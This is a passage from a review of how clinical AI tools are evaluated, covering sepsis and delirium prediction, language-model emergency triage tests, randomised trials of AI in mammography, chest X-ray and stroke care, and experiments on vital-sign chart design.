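Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of the model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition often used in research, 0.94 with one based on US quality reporting, and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. At the threshold Dutta and colleagues chose for Sepsis-3, staff would evaluate 8.7 patients to find one case.

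The choice of patients mattered even more. Two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

A correct alert may be late even if it comes before the official onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before onset.

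Stored records also can't contain cases that everyone missed. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model spotted sepsis that nobody treated, its alert would count as a false alarm. An alert could also count as correct because it prompted a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define a case. Staff in this study saw the alerts, though sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. Neither design shows whether patients do better when staff see the alerts.

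### A delirium risk tool and a bedside test

In *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*, Franceschini, Valentini and colleagues (2026) followed 2,002 patients on a trauma ward in Graz, Austria. An AI tool estimated each patient's risk of delirium (sudden confusion) from hospital records. Nurses also gave each patient the 4AT, a short bedside test of alertness, memory and attention. The researchers compared both results from the day of admission with whether the patient had delirium at any time during the stay.

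| | AI tool | 4AT | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| With delirium, flagged (of 189) | 165 | 53 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 1,813) | 473 | 67 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 28% | 0% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 3.9 | 2.3 | no one flagged |
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 89.9% | 90.6% |

Although the AI tool has the lowest accuracy of the three, it is probably the best for its purpose of choosing patients for preventive care, such as early mobilisation and help with sleep. It found 112 more patients than the 4AT and raised 406 more false alarms, or 3.6 for each extra patient found. That seems worthwhile when a false alarm means only some unneeded attention.

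The comparison is unfair to the 4AT, as Franceschini and colleagues acknowledge. The 4AT detects delirium that is already present, but they used it to predict delirium that might begin days later. In a meta-analysis they cite, its sensitivity and specificity were each 87% when clinicians used it as intended. The definition of a case also favoured the AI tool somewhat. Of the 189 patients, 21 counted as cases only because they had had delirium during an earlier stay, and the tool automatically gives such patients its highest risk. Without them, its sensitivity is still 86%.

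The tool shows nurses a red icon for "very high risk" and a yellow one for "high risk". Its developers set percentile cut-offs to mark 5% of patients red and 10% yellow, but on this ward 15% were red and 17% yellow. Delirium occurred in 36% of the red patients, 17% of the yellow ones and 2% of those without an icon. The colours ranked patients well, but a nurse who took red to mean that delirium was likely would have been wrong for about two in three red patients.

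Franceschini and colleagues argue that a rising number of false alarms could indicate success, because good preventive care stops flagged patients from becoming delirious. That is possible, but a tool that flagged the wrong patients would produce the same numbers. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by comparing similar patients with and without the tool.

### Under-triage and over-triage behind one accuracy figure

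Most emergency departments in the US sort patients into five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Researchers often report the share of cases in which a tool picks exactly the right level. This exact-match accuracy counts a heart attack sent to the waiting room and a sprained ankle seen too soon as equal errors. Two tools could each have 70% accuracy even if one rates all the cases it gets wrong as less urgent than they are, which endangers patients, and the other rates them as more urgent, which lengthens the queue.

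In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) present SAFE-Triage, an evaluation method that separates the two errors. They used 10,030 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records, to try it on two tools that question patients and assign an urgency level. One tool was a language model with written instructions, and the other added fixed rules to the instructions.

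| | Language model | Language model with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Under-triage among level 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |

The version without rules is more accurate because it under-triages far less often, although it over-triages slightly more. But it still under-triaged two-thirds of the most urgent patients (level 1), placing nearly all of them at level 2. Few patients are at level 1, so these errors have little effect on the overall under-triage rate of 13.1%. The version with rules put 45% of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower, where they might wait a long time.

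A low under-triage rate is not enough either, since a tool that put every patient at level 1 would never under-triage. Heerschap and colleagues also report an "acceptable" accuracy, which counts a rating as correct if it matches the reference level or is one level more urgent. It was 86.1% without rules and 67.2% with them. This measure is safer for the individual patient than exact-match accuracy, but it does not account for the extra crowding that over-triage causes.

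Heerschap and colleagues ran each case in a separate set of 40 cases 20 times. The version with rules gave the same level every time, while the other version gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. Two critical care doctors rated the less consistent version higher on every aspect they assessed, so consistency was a poor guide to quality. Both versions scored lowest on asking enough questions, which a test on completed records can examine only indirectly.

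### An emergency rate from four written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for consumers, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, for a total of 960 responses. The assistant chose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that it also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor.

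The 52% is based on little evidence. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in the released data that only four of the 60 cases had "emergency department now" as the sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 64 responses, and 33 of these (51.6%) were too low.

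Of those 33 responses, 28 concerned asthma, so the assistant under-triaged in 88% of the asthma responses but only 16% of the ketoacidosis ones. The average is far from the rate for either disease, and it could have been much higher or lower with a different choice of emergencies. The 64 responses are useful for learning whether a patient's race or gender changes the advice, but they cover only two emergencies, too few to show how often the assistant misses emergencies in general.

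Fraile Navarro and colleagues also suspected that the test's format had affected the answers. The original instructions required a letter from A to D and didn't allow the assistant to ask the patient questions. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they tested five other models on 17 new cases. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-answer runs. Two Claude models chose it every time in both formats. The researchers concluded that the failures were due to the format rather than the models' ability.

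They later narrowed that claim after a more careful test. This time they used the original 60 cases and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they tested the wording of the case separately from the form of the answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
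| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient would write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient would write it | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now did worse than letters, reversing the first result. Accuracy varied by less than six points between formats while under-triage of emergencies tripled, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the largest effect.

In every free-text error on the emergency cases, the model advised seeing a doctor soon, typically the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones now and to go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted every model's answers into letters, and they usually scored the ketoacidosis advice as "within 24–48 hours". One physician, who reviewed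 only two such answers, agreed with that reading and considered the advice safe, but a patient who puts off the check could still come to harm.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so their replication doesn't clear it of under-triage. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency cases when given the basic version of each, without the 16 variations. Each format produced new answers, so the replication also can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. It does show that a single under-triage rate is of little use without the question format, the answer format and the list of emergencies used to calculate it.

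### Testing the probabilities themselves

A letter doesn't show how sure the model is. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible action, alongside four general language models asked to give probabilities. The main test had 135 decision points from 62 cases. At each decision point, the models could ask for more information or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

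You and colleagues scored the choice of action by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four actions. They scored the probabilities by the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.75 for a model that gives each action a probability of 25%. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its top choice and how often that choice is right. The last row of the table is a baseline that ignores the patient and always uses the frequencies of the four actions in an earlier set of cases as its probabilities.

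| | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Need for more information recognised (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.461 | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.510 | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 |
| GPT Luna | 0.512 | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 |
| GPT Sol | 0.564 | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 |
| Fixed frequencies | below 0.416 | 0.730 | 0.009 | 0 |

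GPT Sol chose the best actions, and Jev had the best Brier score, though its lead over DeepSeek Flash and GPT Sol is small for a test with 62 cases. Gemini's probabilities were worse than giving every action 25%. The baseline had by far the lowest calibration error, so a vendor who advertised that figure alone could make a useless tool look excellent. Jev did slightly worse than the baseline on log loss, another measure of probabilities.

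Jev recognised 22 of the 26 urgent cases but only 3 of the 37 points where it should have asked for more information. When You and colleagues asked it separately whether the information was sufficient, it recognised 36 of the 37, but it also asked for more at 54 of the other 98 points. It was asking more often without being much better at identifying when more information was needed. The probabilities behind these answers had a Brier score of 0.212, no better than the 0.199 from giving every case the same probability.

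You et al. turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning to compare fast responses, so the models might do better on slower settings. A second test asked whether 453 health conversations called for emergency care. Jev again had the best Brier score (0.299, against 0.306 for GPT Sol) and GPT Sol the best macro-F1.

The models' weakness at recognising missing information matters more in live use than in most written tests, because whoever writes a case has already chosen the relevant facts. Real patients leave facts out, and a good triage nurse asks for them. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving the models scripted replies to their questions and scoring only the final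 advice. Scripted replies would still not show whether a frightened or sceptical patient follows the advice. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, regards triage of real patients as the decisive test.

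## Trials and live use: does AI triage help patients?

To find out whether a tool helps patients, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians had it with similar patients whose clinicians did not. The fairest way is to assign the tool at random to patients, days or hospitals. Researchers have done this for breast cancer screening, suspected lung cancer, stroke and sepsis.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

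In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading.

The trial used Transpara, the program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About 90% of the images therefore had a single reader. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, so the trial tested triage and detection support together.

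In the same paper's records, the AI version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. The consequences of a triage miss were fairly mild in this trial because a radiologist still read the image.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
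| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the review that gives the detection rates, also reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload. This is about what the triage rule should produce. For every 100 women, reading 90 mammograms once and ten twice takes 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction.

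In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, but accuracy was about 98% in both groups and would have been about 99% if nobody had been recalled.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the cancers that screening failed to catch in time. The researchers had decided to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI met this criterion. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers and colleagues say the trial was not powered to show superiority.

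The sensitivity figure may overstate the benefit to patients. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, or roughly one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. Some of the other six would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is somewhat reassuring because in-situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The results so far don't include data on deaths.

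The trial can't separate the effects of triage and detection support. Triage reduced the amount of reading, but it can hardly explain the extra cancers found, since removing a second reader gives nobody a new chance to spot one. The detection support, which showed radiologists marks and scores, is a likelier explanation. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study where a single radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. A hospital that buys the software only to sort mammograms should expect less reading, but it may not find more cancers.

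### Chest X-rays: a faster report but no faster diagnosis

A British trial, LungIMPACT, tested the effect of triage alone. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, studied 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts in England. Software called qXR analysed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could always see its marks. On randomly chosen days, the software also notified staff of the X-rays it classed as abnormal, so that they could report those first.

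The software flagged 503 (90%) of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer. A flag could mean any kind of abnormality, not just suspected cancer. The table shows the median time from the X-ray to each later step.

| | AI prioritisation on | AI prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
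| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The tool shortened the time to the report by 13 hours, a difference far too large to be due to chance. None of the later differences was statistically significant, and the cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis. The researchers would have called the tool a success if they had measured only the time to the report, which is where the queueing models stop.

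The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so the trial alone can't rule out a gain of about a week. But a report that arrives 13 hours earlier seems unlikely to speed up diagnosis by that much. In England, patients whose family doctor requests a chest CT wait a median of 15 days for it, so an X-ray report that comes half a day sooner mostly means that the patient starts that wait half a day sooner.

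According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, patients might be asked to wait for their result and have a CT the same day, if possible. This rarely happened. 88 patients had a same-day CT with prioritisation on, and 84 with it off.

An earlier trial without AI suggests that the missing steps were immediate reporting and same-day CT. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomised half-day sessions at one London hospital. In some sessions, radiographers reported each X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT if they suspected cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days in these sessions and 63 days in the standard sessions.

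Standard reports in that trial took a median of one hour. Patients in the immediate sessions got their reports only about an hour earlier but their diagnoses a month earlier, so the benefit probably came from reaching patients while they were still in the building. The trial had only 49 lung cancers, so the true gain could be considerably smaller than a month.

A more accurate program would not have changed LungIMPACT's result. Even if qXR had flagged all 558 patients, the extra 55 would have joined the same queue for CT. Woznitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals installing X-ray software for such patients leave out prioritisation. They did not test whether the software's marks help, because staff saw them on all days.

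The software also raised false alarms. It disagreed with the final report about at least one finding on 30% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and saw nothing that needed action in 81%. Staff said they could dismiss most false findings quickly, but a habit of dismissing flags could lead them to dismiss a correct one. In 53 patients with lung cancer, the software had flagged the X-ray but the final report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was marked abnormal by both. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases where the person reporting was definitely wrong, and a flag for something unrelated, such as an enlarged heart, would not have helped anyone find the tumour.

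### Stroke alerts, and how before-and-after studies mislead

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often pull it out through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy. The sooner they do it, the better it works. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested software from Viz.ai at four Houston hospitals. The software analysed scans of the brain's arteries and sent alerts to the stroke team's phones, on average within five minutes. The team could also use the app to view the scans and message each other.

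The hospitals switched on the alerts one after another, mostly in random order (a stepped-wedge design). In the middle of the trial, some hospitals had the alerts and others didn't, so the researchers could account for improvements that happened everywhere.

Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the alerts cut the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure, which had been about 100 minutes, by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). When the researchers also adjusted for the date, the estimate stayed the same, but the confidence interval widened to 0.5 to 22 minutes.

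The share of patients who could live independently after 90 days rose from 32% to 42%, but with so few patients this could easily be chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which was statistically significant. Saving eleven minutes can't plausibly have prevented more than half of the deaths. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation, though they point out that fewer patients in the later group had a blocked carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death.

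It is also unclear how much of the 11 minutes came from the software spotting clots. The shared messages may have helped, and staff may have hurried because colleagues could now see how long they took. The trial counted only patients who had the procedure, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the team answered or how many blocked arteries the software missed.

Most other studies of stroke software compare a hospital before and after it installed the tool. Hospitals are always trying to speed up stroke care, partly because US accreditors measure it, so care tends to be faster in the later period with or without the software.

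A study of English hospitals shows how large this effect can be. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (2025), followed 26 hospitals that introduced Brainomix 360 Stroke. The share of their stroke patients who had a thrombectomy doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%, but it also rose at the other English hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the share at the 26 hospitals had risen in the same proportion without the software, it would have reached about 3.7%. The software could then account for about 0.9 of the 2.3 percentage points gained.

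That comparison probably hides some of the effect of AI software, because 69% of the other hospitals were using it too by the end of the later period. It could also exaggerate the effect, because the 26 hospitals weren't chosen at random and may have been keener to improve. Four of the researchers work for Brainomix.

Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. Those who needed a transfer left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes when staff had used the software and 192 minutes when they had not. This comparison may be biased because staff had used the software for only about half of all patients, and these tended to have more severe strokes. A doctor who already suspects a blocked artery also has more reason to run the software and to call an ambulance quickly, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that someone recorded.

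It is also hard to judge a tool's effect when a hospital changes something else at the same time. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied two Catalan hospitals that send stroke patients elsewhere for thrombectomy. The maker of their software reported 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity on scans of the arteries. After the hospitals introduced it, the time from arrival to the start of treatment fell by about 31 minutes. But the time until staff requested a transfer, which the software was meant to shorten, hardly changed (59 minutes before, 61 after).

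The gain seems to have come from extra scans at the two hospitals. They scanned the arteries of 28% of these patients before the change and 81% afterwards, so the receiving hospital repeated fewer scans. They could have done this without AI, although the software may have made them more willing to. The patients also differed, as 31% had a blocked large artery before the change and 49% did afterwards. Disability after 90 days was the same in both periods.

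*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that the median time from scan to procedure in Gothenburg fell from 47 to 35 minutes after the hospital introduced stroke software. The fall is close to the Houston result, which makes it more believable, but the study had no comparison hospitals without the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, however, cites a study of triage software for brain bleeds in which radiologists' turnaround time did not improve.

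### Sepsis alerts: from the flag to the antibiotic

A sepsis alert helps only if a clinician reads it, believes it and treats the patient sooner than they otherwise would have. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) tracked these steps at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The alert system, TREWS, flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%. About one in four flagged patients had sepsis.

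Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, far above the usual response rate of 6% to 45% given by Henry and colleagues. But clinicians agreed that the patient had sepsis in only 5,388 of the 9,805 cases. Sensitivity therefore falls from 82% to 55% if only the cases they accepted are counted.

Clinicians rejected some alerts for patients who clearly needed treatment. Henry and colleagues studied 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians answered within three hours and who went on to have a long course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%), and did so more often when the patient lacked typical symptoms. Alerts could help these patients most, because doctors are least likely to recognise their sepsis unaided.

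For other patients, the alert came too late to matter. Only 3,775 of the flagged patients with sepsis had no antibiotic order before the alert and then received antibiotics within a day. The rest included people whose doctors had already ordered the drugs. (The first Epic model had the same problem in stored records.)

Clinicians were also less likely to answer an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours, which fits the idea that false alarms make clinicians less attentive. They were more likely to answer if they had dealt with an alert recently.

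Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than patients whose alerts were dismissed or left unanswered. This is weak evidence that the alert saved the time, because a doctor who confirms an alert believes the patient has sepsis and would have ordered antibiotics early without the alert.

Much of the research on sepsis alerts is not randomised. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* reviewed 36 studies, only six of them randomised. It estimates that alerts cut the risk of death by 29%, but it used the non-randomised studies as its starting point, so their biases affect the estimate.

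Randomised trials report smaller gains in time. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two trials of alerts about patients arriving at hospital. At a Thai hospital, a machine learning model with an AUROC of 0.93 raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time from triage to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. In the other trial, with 598 emergency patients, it fell by 42 minutes, from 3.0 hours to 2.3. With the alert, patients in that trial also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without it.

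The second hospital had more time to save, just as a busy radiology department gains more from triage than a quiet one. It also automatically messaged a pharmacist along with the warning, so a particular person knew a drug was needed. The trial can't show whether the warning alone would have helped as much.

Staff sometimes get a message and still don't act. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a randomised trial of 1,377 patients. Automated pages went to staff who were about to miss the standard tests and treatments for the first three hours of sepsis care.

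| | With pages | Without pages |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ordered all the recommended care | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| Staff delivered all the recommended care | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Patient died | 8.4% | 8.3% |

The difference in delivered care was 5.6 percentage points, so the pages changed the care of about one patient in 18. Even if full care halved a patient's risk of death, which would be an enormous effect, mortality among all the paged patients would fall only from 8.3% to about 8.1%, too small a change for a trial of this size to detect. The unchanged death rate therefore doesn't prove that the recommended care is useless.

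Patients can still do better when doctors receive alerts. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a model that reads heart traces and warns doctors when a hospital patient has a high risk of dying. The trial randomised 39 doctors and their 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome.

A much simpler alert also did well in a stepped-wedge trial at five Saudi hospitals. The trial covered 45 wards and about 60,000 adults, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The alert used qSOFA, a score that checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and went off when two of these signs were present. The hospitals trained staff to respond and expected them to acknowledge each alert. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days.

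The Thai researchers had found qSOFA significantly less accurate than their own model, yet only qSOFA had a proven effect on deaths, perhaps because the Saudi wards had a plan for every alert. The comparison is loose, since the Thai trial analysed only 574 patients with sepsis and would probably have missed a real fall in deaths. To find out which alert saves more lives, a hospital would have to test both on its own wards, with the same staff and the same instructions for responding.

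## Timed experiments on reading vital signs as numbers or colours

An alert or a risk estimate helps only if a busy clinician reads it correctly in the time available. The most direct tests of speed and error used vital signs, such as pulse, blood pressure and temperature. These are measured values, not AI estimates, so the results apply to AI displays only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because a chart that puts every pulse above 100 on a red background uses a colour band with a preset cut-off, as does a screen that shows every risk above 20% in red.

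### Six observation charts in Queensland

Nurses record vital signs on observation charts, and Australian hospitals used many different designs. Horswill, Preece and colleagues (2010) compared six paper charts in *Detecting abnormal vital signs on six observation charts*. One gave every vital sign as a written number. Another, in black and white, plotted three vital signs as graphs and gave the rest as numbers. Two marked abnormal values with coloured bands, mostly on graphs. The other two were versions of the Adult Deterioration Detection System (ADDS) chart, a new coloured chart that the researchers had designed after finding 1,189 usability problems in 25 existing charts.

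The participants were 45 doctors and nurses, and 44 novices, most of them people from the university with no medical training. Everyone memorised the normal ranges of eight vital signs and had to score full marks on a test before starting. Each person judged 48 charts, eight of each design. Each chart showed 13 sets of readings based on a real patient's records, and half of the charts contained a single abnormal value. The participant said "normal" or "abnormal" while a researcher timed the answer with a stopwatch.

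The two groups together were wrong on 32.6% of the all-number charts and 9.8% of the better ADDS charts. Guessing would be wrong on 50%. The two older coloured charts each had an error rate of roughly 24%, about two and a half times that of the better ADDS chart. Like accuracy, these error rates give misses and false alarms the same weight.

The doctors and nurses read the older coloured charts faster than the all-number chart but did not make significantly fewer errors with them. There may still have been a real difference that was too small to detect with 45 people, since novices did make significantly fewer errors with the coloured charts. The differences between the coloured charts are stronger evidence that colour alone doesn't explain the improvement. All four had coloured bands with the same cut-offs, yet the better ADDS chart led to less than half as many errors as either of the older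 two.

Something else about the ADDS design must have helped. It gives each vital sign its own graph, puts the most critical ones near the top and prints the scale on both sides. A bold line after every third column helps people avoid reading the wrong column. Horswill and colleagues point out that the charts differed in several such ways, so their experiment can't show which mattered.

Christofidis (2015), in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*, reports a later experiment in which both experienced nurses and novices were slower and less accurate when blood pressure and heart rate were plotted on the same graph than on separate graphs. Many hospitals use the combined graph, and most health professionals in a survey said they preferred it. Another experiment tested whether familiarity could make up for a poor design.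 Doctors and nurses who were used to a chart like the worst one still made up to 5.4 times as many errors with it as with the ADDS charts.

In the 2010 experiment, the professionals were also wrong as often as the novices, and doctors did no better than nurses. The professionals were significantly faster than the novices only on the two charts without coloured bands. Horswill and colleagues suggest that the professionals might have made fewer errors on those charts if they had taken as long as the novices did.

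That is possible because the researchers timed the answers but set no time limit, so participants chose how long to look. The experiment therefore can't show how many errors a nurse would make with only five seconds to look. The room was also quiet, and participants knew they were being tested. Horswill and colleagues think error rates could be higher on a real ward.

### Colour, dots and written numbers tested separately

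Christofidis, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *Observation chart design features affect the detection of patient deterioration*, separated the effect of colour from that of other features. They made eight versions of the ADDS chart, which covered every combination of three choices:

- readings marked as dots or written as numbers
- cut-offs shown as coloured bands on the graphs or listed in a separate table
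- rows for scores grouped at the bottom of the page or placed under each vital sign

Those rows are for early-warning scores. A nurse gives each reading points according to how far it is from the normal range, then adds up the points. Half of the participants saw charts with the scores filled in, and the other half saw the letter U, for "unrecorded", in the same boxes.

The researchers had 205 novices each judge 64 charts on a computer screen by clicking either a "normal" button or the abnormal vital sign. They excluded people who failed a final test of the normal ranges or were wrong more than half the time, which left 188 for the analysis. The table gives the average improvements that Christofidis reports.

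| Change to the chart | Scores missing | Scores filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Dots instead of written numbers: time saved | 2.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Dots instead of written numbers: reduction in errors | 2.6 percentage points | not significant |
| Coloured bands instead of a table: time saved | 3.9 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Coloured bands instead of a table: reduction in errors | 2.2 percentage points | not significant |

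Colour saved more time than dots did, but the two reduced errors by about the same amount. Their combined reduction was less than five percentage points, while the error rates of the best and worst charts in the 2010 experiment differed by almost 23 points. Most of that gap probably came from other features, although the two experiments used different participants and charts.

The experiment's design also favoured written numbers. Each number appeared on a graph at the height matching its value, so its position showed whether it was high or low. The all-number chart of 2010 did not have this cue.

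When the chart already showed early-warning scores (right-hand column), colour saved less than a second and made no significant difference to errors. People who had the scores were also faster and more accurate overall. Whoever wrote a score had already compared the reading with the cut-offs. Much of the benefit of colour may therefore come from marking a value as abnormal, which a suitable number can also do.

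All the scores in this experiment were correct, but nurses on real wards sometimes leave scores out or get them wrong. Printed coloured bands require no arithmetic, though someone still has to plot the reading in the right place.

The position of the score rows mattered less. Grouping them saved 0.6 seconds when the scores were missing but added 0.6 seconds when they were filled in.

Faster reading on a test doesn't prove that patients benefit. Christofidis mentions clinical studies that associate the ADDS chart with 45% fewer cardiac arrests. But a hospital that introduces a new chart may change its training and monitoring rules at the same time, and those changes could account for some of the drop. The before-and-after studies of stroke software have the same limitation.

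### An animated patient seen for three seconds

Anaesthetists rarely look at a monitor for as long as the chart readers could. They typically glance at it for one or two seconds at a time, according to Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020), in *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*. In a study of simulated emergencies, *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, staff spent about 5% of their time looking at the monitor.

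Tscholl and colleagues at the University Hospital Zurich designed a display called Visual Patient to be read at a glance. It replaces the usual numbers and curves with an animated figure that shows 11 vital signs. The figure pulses with the heartbeat, and its skin turns purple when blood oxygen is too low. Ice crystals surround it when body temperature is too low, and heat waves when it is too high. The software sorts each measurement into a category such as "too low", "normal" or "too high" before it draws the figure.

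Rössler, Kaserer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Classroom Instruction to Individual Instruction*, taught 42 nurse anaesthetists to use the avatar in a half-hour class. The nurses then saw monitor displays on a screen for either three or ten seconds. After the screen went dark, they reported the state of each vital sign or said they hadn't perceived it. The table gives the median number of correct answers, along with results from another experiment that Tscholl and colleagues describe. In that experiment, six patients appeared on one screen, and participants had to recall the vital signs of the two who were critically ill.

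| Display | Viewing time | Numbers and curves | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | 3 seconds | 3 | 6 |
| One patient | 10 seconds | 6 | 6 |
| Six patients | 10 seconds | 7 | 11 |
| Six patients | 30 seconds | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The avatar helped most when people had little time for the amount of information on the screen. When they had ten seconds, its advantage disappeared with one patient but not with six. The advantage does not end at a fixed point, though. In the first comparison of the two displays, the avatar still almost doubled the number of vital signs that 32 anaesthetists recalled after ten seconds. They had received individual teaching, which seems to help. Sixteen of them read an average of 8.5 vital signs correctly with the avatar, compared with 6.2 for the nurses taught as a class.

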